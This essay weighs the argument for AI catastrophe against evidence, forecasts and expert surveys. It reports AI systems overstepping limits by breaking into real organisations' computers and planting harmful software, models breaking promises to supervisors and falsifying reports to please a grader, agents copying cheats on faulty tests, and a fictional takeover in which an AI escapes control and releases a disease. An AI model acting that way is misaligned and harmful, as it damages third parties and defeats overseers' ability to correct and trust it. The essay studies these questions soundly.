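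The RAND Corporation, a research institute best known for its work on national security, has produced the nearest thing to an estimate of what human extinction by AI would physically require. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, describes how he and his colleagues set aside their scepticism and asked how an AI could kill everyone. They found extinction possible but extremely difficult, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, and considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. Extinction is difficult partly because there are so many people. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive.

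The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on such dangers, replied that an AI in control could take as long as it liked, and that past genocides show that killing a population one controls does not require advanced technology. That is a fair criticism of any estimate of the resources needed that covers only a single sudden attack. But the reply assumes the AI has already gained control, which is the step in dispute. RAND's work helps to show how hard it would be to kill everyone from a weak position. An estimate for gaining control would have to include how much computing power, money and human help a system needs to resist correction, and how much its opponents could use against it.

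Losing control of AI could be a catastrophe even if it didn't cause extinction. Thorstad mentions several reasons to doubt this last premise, such as the possibility that our artificial successors would be wiser than we are. Carlsmith objects to AI systems taking power from us against our will, though he does not assume that humans should always keep it. Most people would easily be persuaded that such a takeover would be a disaster.

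Without the missing budget, nobody can derive a confident probability of catastrophe from the mechanism, but its absence does not refute the argument. Arthur Holmes was largely right that currents moved the continents, although he could not demonstrate them. Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of catastrophe goes well beyond what the specified links support, and so would near-certainty that people will always be able to correct their AI systems.

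### What a scenario can do

Writers often use a story to illustrate how an AI catastrophe could happen. Part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book follows Sable, a fictional AI that escapes its developer's control, acquires money, manipulates people into working for it and eventually releases an engineered disease. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect events to follow this path. They compare the situation to playing chess against a far stronger opponent, where you can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat you.

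The chess comparison explains how someone can be sure of an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. However, chess players start with equal forces and can see the whole board. A grandmaster who starts without most of his pieces can lose to an amateur. An AI might start without money, factories or legal authority, so the comparison works only if the AI's advantage in skill outweighs that handicap, which the missing budget would have to show.

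Sable's story is a counterexample to the claim that no route to catastrophe exists, provided that each step is possible. Adding steps makes a story more vivid but less probable. If it has ten steps and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Catastrophe could still be likely, because there may be many other routes to it, but a gripping story does not make it so. Several such stories do not confirm one another, since their writers have usually read the same books. The legends Velikovsky cited had a similar problem when one people had borrowed them from another.

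The analogy with human evolution is different because it concerns something that happened. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet people invented contraception. They also like artificial sweeteners, which taste sweet but lack the energy that made a liking for sugar useful. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that an AI may likewise end up with aims very different from those its developers trained for.

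Evolution is evidence against the idea that selecting for a result always produces a mind that aims at that result. But it is one case, and it differed from AI training in important ways. Developers can choose the training data, test a system, examine its internal workings and train it again, while natural selection involved no planning or inspection of brains.

Carlsmith notes a similar limit to the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Some argue that humans now decide the fate of chimpanzees mainly because humans are more intelligent. But chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, and they are much cleverer than mice without ever having controlled the fate of mice. Carlsmith still finds the general picture worrying. In a shorter version of his report, he describes AI development as learning to build "something akin to a second advanced species".

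Narayanan and Kapoor reject that picture in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and compare AI to electricity and the internet instead. Neither this comparison nor the one to a species fits very well, since electricity does not make plans and no other species has had makers who could copy it, retrain it and switch it off. How far people can keep doing those things depends on the AI systems themselves, so an analogy cannot show how far that is.

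### Are the warnings a kind of myth?

Some critics describe AI warnings in the language of religion. Prospect, for instance, refers to "AI prophets" such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The phrase suggests that they rely on revelation. But just before using it, the magazine reports Kokotajlo's description of cases in which AI systems seemed to lie to their users. Even if he misinterpreted those cases, he was appealing to observations that other people could examine.

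One way to test the comparison is to remove the stories and see how much support is left. Without the legends, Velikovsky would have had almost no reason to think that Venus had passed close to the Earth. Every premise of the AI argument is as well supported without Sable as with it. Removing the analogy with evolution takes away some support for the premise about aims, but the evidence from real training still supports it. Critics who call the warnings a myth have therefore not shown that the argument treats fiction as evidence, although individual readers may well find Sable more convincing than they should.

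Explaining a belief by its emotional appeal doesn't show whether it is true either. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular because people want it to be true. Critics who attribute AI warnings to a longing for the apocalypse argue the same way from the other side, much as Velikovsky did when he blamed amnesia for the rejection of his theory. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, more sensibly insists that all that matters is whether the book's central claim is correct.

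The argument would resemble Velikovsky's theory of amnesia in a more troubling way if someone treated an AI's bad behaviour as proof that it is dangerous and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. Then no test could count against the argument. Carlsmith's point about concealment does not go that far. Suppose 60% of dangerous systems would misbehave in a certain test, compared with 20% of safe ones. Then 40% of dangerous systems and 80% of safe ones would behave well. Good behaviour is half as likely from a dangerous system, so it is evidence against danger. If dangerous systems learn to hide their aims and also misbehave only 20% of the time, both kinds pass equally often and the test is useless. Good behaviour would be a sign of danger only if dangerous systems passed more often than safe ones, and in that case failing would be a sign of safety.

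## The AI catastrophe argument: evidence, forecasts and expert opinion

A future catastrophe caused by AI has left no physical trace like the iridium layer, but that alone does not rule out evidence for or against the argument. Scientists already accept one claim about a future catastrophe, that another large asteroid will hit the Earth unless people deflect it.

### How astronomers estimate the risk of an impact

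Astronomers estimate the risk by counting asteroids, as the Alvarez team did. If N asteroids of some size cross the Earth's orbit, and each has an average chance p of hitting the Earth in a given year, the expected number of impacts per year is

F = Np.

*Apophis source population and Earth encounter frequency of Apophis-like bodies* (2026) quotes figures that Davide Farnocchia and Paul Chodas used in 2021 for asteroids more than about 420 metres across. They put the number of these asteroids (N) at 3,025 and the average chance that any one of them hits Earth in a given year (p) at 1.66 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplying the two gives an impact frequency (F) of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or one impact every 200,000 years.

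The same paper recalculates how often an asteroid this large passes as close to the Earth as Apophis will in 2029, about 38,000 km from the Earth's centre. The new estimate is once in 4,620 years, compared with Farnocchia and Chodas's once in 7,500. The estimates differ by less than a factor of two, and the difference comes from identifiable choices, such as how many asteroids to count and how to allow for the Earth's gravity.

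According to *Planetary Exploration Horizon 2061 Report, Chapter 3* (2022), a 1 km asteroid hits the Earth about every million years and a 10 km one every few hundred million years. In 2022 astronomers knew of only about 30% of the objects wider than 140 metres, and they estimated the number of others from how many their surveys were likely to miss. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) used a population model of this kind and found that an asteroid wider than 140 metres is more likely to hit the Earth than lightning is to strike a given person.

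Craters on the Earth and Moon provide a separate check on these rates, and geologists have dated some of them, including Chicxulub. Astronomers have also predicted small impacts. In October 2008 they spotted an asteroid about 4 metres wide and calculated that it would hit northern Sudan the next day. It did, and searchers later found fragments of it.

Known physics supports the AI argument only in the weak sense that no law forbids the catastrophe. Celestial mechanics gives a value for p, but no theory gives the chance that a particular AI system will take control. There is also no N, because nobody can observe a population of civilisations that built such systems and record the outcomes. Past impacts left craters, but no earlier AI takeover has left comparable evidence. Small asteroids obey the same laws as large ones, but people disagree about whether an AI that cheats on a programming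 test is a small version of an AI that seizes power.

The lack of past AI catastrophes is weak evidence against a future one. Nobody had built a system capable of causing one, so people who fear a catastrophe and people who don't would both have expected none so far, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1.

### What could serve as a trace

Some of the argument's premises concern existing AI systems, so researchers can look for evidence about them. The most useful premise to test is that training tends to produce systems with unsafe aims that still look good enough to deploy. The closest equivalent to the Alvarez iridium evidence would be a pattern of behaviour that other researchers can measure again in the same model.

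The pattern would also have to exclude more ordinary explanations, as the plutonium and isotope tests excluded a supernova. A model might misbehave because it imitates its training text, which includes accounts of people cheating and stories about rogue machines. Its habit of finishing tasks might make it carry on when it should stop. Or the experimenters might have set up an artificial situation in which almost any system would misbehave.

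### Apes, actors and AI scheming

Researchers have reported many cases of AI models deceiving people, cheating or resisting shutdown. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they argue that much of the research on this "scheming" repeats the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. They want better evidence because they take the danger seriously.

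The ape studies began promisingly. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. A gorilla called Koko learned more than 1,000. But the researchers mostly noted the most impressive moments, without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for its wild relatives. When he recorded every session and counted the signs, he found that one 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated demand for an orange, and that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

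Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, hired a human worker through TaskRabbit and lied to him by claiming to be blind. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In a study of deliberate underperformance, the researchers instructed models to give wrong answers, so the results may show only that models follow instructions. In an experiment where a model blackmailed an employee, the scenario had closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal.

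They also think that menacing stories make ordinary confusion look sinister. A model told both to finish its work no matter what and to shut itself down may waver between the two. A model told to recommend one dessert and given information that another is better might waver in the same way, but nobody would cite that as an existential risk.

How much these criticisms matter depends on what a study is meant to establish. One clear violation refutes the claim that a model always obeys its developer's rules, and a control group would add little. A single case can also show that a model is capable of something, provided it could not have done it by accident. But controls are essential for estimating how often a model misbehaves, or for explaining why.

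In the same paper, Summerfield and colleagues object to researchers writing that a model "pretends" or "understands". They compare models to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. But it is hard to define deception without mentioning what the deceiver believes. The comparison works better for a model that only writes text than for one connected to real computers, which can do damage whatever part it is playing.

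Later papers have largely accepted the call for better methods. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) concedes that many experiments lack hypotheses and do not resemble ordinary use, and examines public reports of real incidents instead. *Position* (2026) extends the criticism to technical methods, noting that similar set-ups for detecting deception gave inconsistent results. Two studies from 2026 have the kind of controls Summerfield and colleagues wanted.

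### Pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two kinds of model behave identically.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several stages of a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs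 while OpenAI's leaders insisted on honesty, and in the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders wanted the task finished at all costs.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but breaking the promise was the way to complete the task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%. The odds ratio is a convenient way to compare the two versions:

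late version: (0.87 ÷ 0.13) ÷ (0.09 ÷ 0.91) ≈ 68

early version: (0.40 ÷ 0.60) ÷ (0.24 ÷ 0.76) ≈ 2.

So the grader's supposed wishes affected the later version far more. A second test, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

Later versions of the model might simply have absorbed the documents better. To check this, Højmark and colleagues set pairs of authorities against each other on harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The four authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's preference for the grader grew during training. Its preferences among the other three changed comparatively little, though absorbing documents better in general would probably have changed those too.

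The researchers also tried the method on models whose aims they already knew. It usually identified the authority each had been trained to please, although a model trained to please users still leaned towards the grader in three of four tests. Another group had trained a model to cheat on programming tests. On one point of style, that model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

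Imitation does not explain the main result well, because both copies had learned from the same human writing, and the invented documents described what people and graders rewarded, not how an AI behaved. Over-persistence alone does not fit either, because a model that kept going until it finished the task would have broken its promise under both sets of documents.

The study rules out the effects of artificial conditions less fully. It covers one training run, mostly short programming tasks, and versions of o3 that had no safety training, so it is weak evidence of how often released models behave this way. Training on the documents may also have had unintended effects on the models. But the result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it has learned about rewards, which supports the premise that unsafe systems can look safe. The result does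 not show that such systems seek power, since a model could satisfy its grader without trying to control it.

### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School studied what happens when AI agents see each other's work. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents wrote programs, but one test for each program was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions forbade code designed just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

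In the first experiment, only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated after the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The result varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied cheats more readily than an OpenAI model did.

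Agents may copy a cheat from the record because it shows them a method that works, or because it suggests that cheating is permitted. Vaid separated these explanations by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. When agents were told that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Permission therefore matters, but so does the method, because most agents still copied the rejected cheat. An AI reviewer offered limited protection. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one in the record.

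The experiments do not resolve the worry about conflicting instructions. When single agents were told in one sentence that code which passed the visible tests was accepted, the number that cheated rose from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. An agent that read this sentence alongside the ban on cheating received mixed signals, much as in the dessert example. Over-persistence may also have contributed, since 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty.

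There is also little sign that exposure gave the agents a lasting aim. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, 39% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

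The study matters to the catastrophe argument mainly because it suggests that when one AI system misbehaves, others may join in rather than oppose it. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Warnings worked much less well once a cheat had been accepted into the record, when 82% of agents still cheated.

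### Models that entered real systems

Laboratory studies cannot show whether models do harm outside the laboratory, but some accidents have shown that they can. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that it had searched about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computers. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target. According to their prompts they had no internet access, but a setup error had given them access.

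In September Anthropic published a fuller assessment, which added a fourth incident. By then it had scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In July the company had suggested that the models attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of a simulation, as the models often wrote in their reasoning. It now withdrew that explanation as too strong.

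Anthropic tested whether an honest mistake explained the incidents by rerunning the models from points partway through them, with altered evidence. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 had put harmful software in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same computer outputs without the history, were much more likely to judge that the outputs came from a real system. An honest mistake is therefore a poor explanation for this incident.

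The other incidents were less troubling. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, but carried on in most reruns.

The tests do not rule out over-persistence, which is close to Anthropic's own conclusion that the models pursued the task recklessly and that their reasoning was biased towards continuing. The models stuck to the exercise, did not hide their actions and did not work with other agents. Anthropic could not find a single root cause in their training, so imitation may also have played a part. The test conditions were unusual too, since the models were told to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards. But the damage was real, so nobody can dismiss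 these cases as fiction.

Over-persistence is still worrying because Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, whether or not they hate anyone. A model that takes over other people's accounts to finish an exercise has done this on a small scale. However, Mythos 5 stopped when the facts were plain, and people can still correct a system that does so. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

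### Forecasts of capability

A forecast can support the catastrophe argument only as far as it tests one of the argument's premises. If a model reaches the predicted score on time, that supports the forecaster's account of progress but not the claim that the model is dangerous, since a safe model could have improved just as fast.

The best-known dated predictions come from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Kokotajlo and his colleagues then thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to match people generally, though their median estimates were later. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure later revised to about 75%. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on a standard programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%.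 OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, but those predictions were already public, and the overall result was unfavourable to them.

Their group, the AI Futures Project, then erred in the other direction. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two members moved their estimates for the automation of programming forward by more than a year. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had barely changed their dates since the Q1 update and felt somewhat more confident (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November.

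METR's November report on Anthropic implied a speed-up of about that size. This outcome favours a rival model that had given it a 50% chance over theirs by more than 12 to 1. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledged the failure and changed their forecasts. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

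The group made the revision after seeing the result, so it does not count as a successful prediction. The revision also depends heavily on one estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of progress anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. When the group fitted its model to the November figure alone, the median date for replacing the best researchers was February 2027. Adding an estimate for May moved that date later. But the new forecast can be proved wrong, since anyone can check it at the end of 2027.

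Forecasters with strong records on short-range questions about other subjects have also underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament, these "superforecasters" gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. In the same tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the specialists' was 3%. Underestimating progress in mathematics is a reason to trust the lower figure less, but it does not show what the right one is.

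### Forecasts of misbehaviour and catastrophe

Predictions about misbehaviour bear more directly on the argument. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues listed "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, among the problems that more capable AI might bring. It has since become common in language models. Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, had the highest rate of detected cheating METR had found in any public model on one of its standard set-ups. The 2016 warning deserves some credit, but it included no rate or date, and researchers had already seen reward hacking in simpler systems.

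Vaid's test was better because he fixed his experimental plans in advance. He predicted that acceptance would drive copying, and agents copied a cheat far more often when it was labelled as accepted than when it had another label or none. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues for making such plans routine. They matter more with AI agents because researchers can easily rerun an experiment until they get the result they want. Evaluators have also had a notable failure, as Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misbehaviour as serious as the break-ins.

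Forecasts of catastrophe itself are much harder to test. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. If no takeover happens by the end of 2027, that will be only weak evidence against his view, because he did not say a takeover was certain.

Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% a year and another at 0.1%. A quiet year favours the second by

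0.999 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11.

At that rate, it would take 22 years without a catastrophe to favour the second person's forecast by 10 to 1. If the first person were right, there would be about a 90% chance of a catastrophe before then, which might leave nobody to check the forecasts. In practice, people will have to rely on evidence about the earlier steps.

### What AI researchers think

The most cited survey of AI researchers, from 2023, covered 2,778 researchers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

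In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich said that some of the questions assumed AI able to do every task would eventually exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. AI Impacts, which organised the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about such outcomes in four ways and got similar results, with medians of 5% on three questions and 10% on the other.

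This rebuts the claim that one badly worded question produced the result, but similar answers to similar questions don't show that the researchers forecast well. Their answers on another subject in the same survey show that their forecasts can be unreliable. Their median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but their median date for the automation of every occupation was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify.

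Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) contrasts the 2023 figures with a University College London survey that let researchers describe their concerns in their own words. They tended to mention misinformation, surveillance and lost jobs. The two results are compatible, because someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about a harm that seems nearly certain.

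*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), published in November, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question as the 2023 survey of researchers and compared the answers. Researchers' views may have changed during the three years of rapid progress since that survey. The models' answers add little independent evidence, because language models learn from human writing, including articles about the survey.

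### Eminent names and financial interests

Individual estimates of the risk from AI vary far more than estimates of the risk from asteroid impacts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, for Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It gives 20% for Yoshua Bengio and 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on the methods behind today's AI. The figures are not strictly comparable, because some refer to extinction and others to any catastrophe. But different definitions can hardly explain why Bengio's and Hinton's figures are at least 1,000 times LeCun's, when the three have such similar expertise.

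Public statements don't settle the question either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts that in 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months later, more than 1,300 people signed a letter from BCS, a British professional body for computing, which called AI a force for good and not a threat to humanity. A signature mainly shows that the signer found the claim plausible. In Polanyi's account, scientists use plausibility to decide which claims to examine, not to establish that they are true.

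The signers' expertise also covers only part of the question. Someone who builds AI systems may know a lot about how fast they are improving, but no one has experience of a system that permanently escaped human control. Geochemists and palaeontologists disagreed about what killed the dinosaurs, but each group knew part of the evidence best.

Some of the most prominent warnings come from people who profit from AI. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, has put the chance that things go catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Such warnings may make their products sound powerful. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, an analyst mocked Anthropic's first report of the break-ins as a boast that it had outdone OpenAI. Self-promotion is a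 less likely motive for the September assessment, since Anthropic replaced an explanation that partly excused its models with one that did not.

Interests can also encourage silence or reassurance. A company that admits its product is dangerous invites lawsuits and regulation, and many sceptics have worked for AI companies too. Researchers who study AI risk, on the other hand, depend on funders who take the risk seriously. A statement is better evidence when it goes against the speaker's interests. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers, and Kokotajlo was prepared to lose valuable OpenAI shares rather than promise not to criticise the company. Their conduct is good evidence that they were sincere, but sincere people can be wrong, as Velikovsky was.

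Financial interests matter less when outsiders can repeat the measurements. Vaid tested released models, so other researchers can repeat his experiments, but Højmark and colleagues needed versions of o3 that only OpenAI holds. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, with wide access to transcripts and employees.
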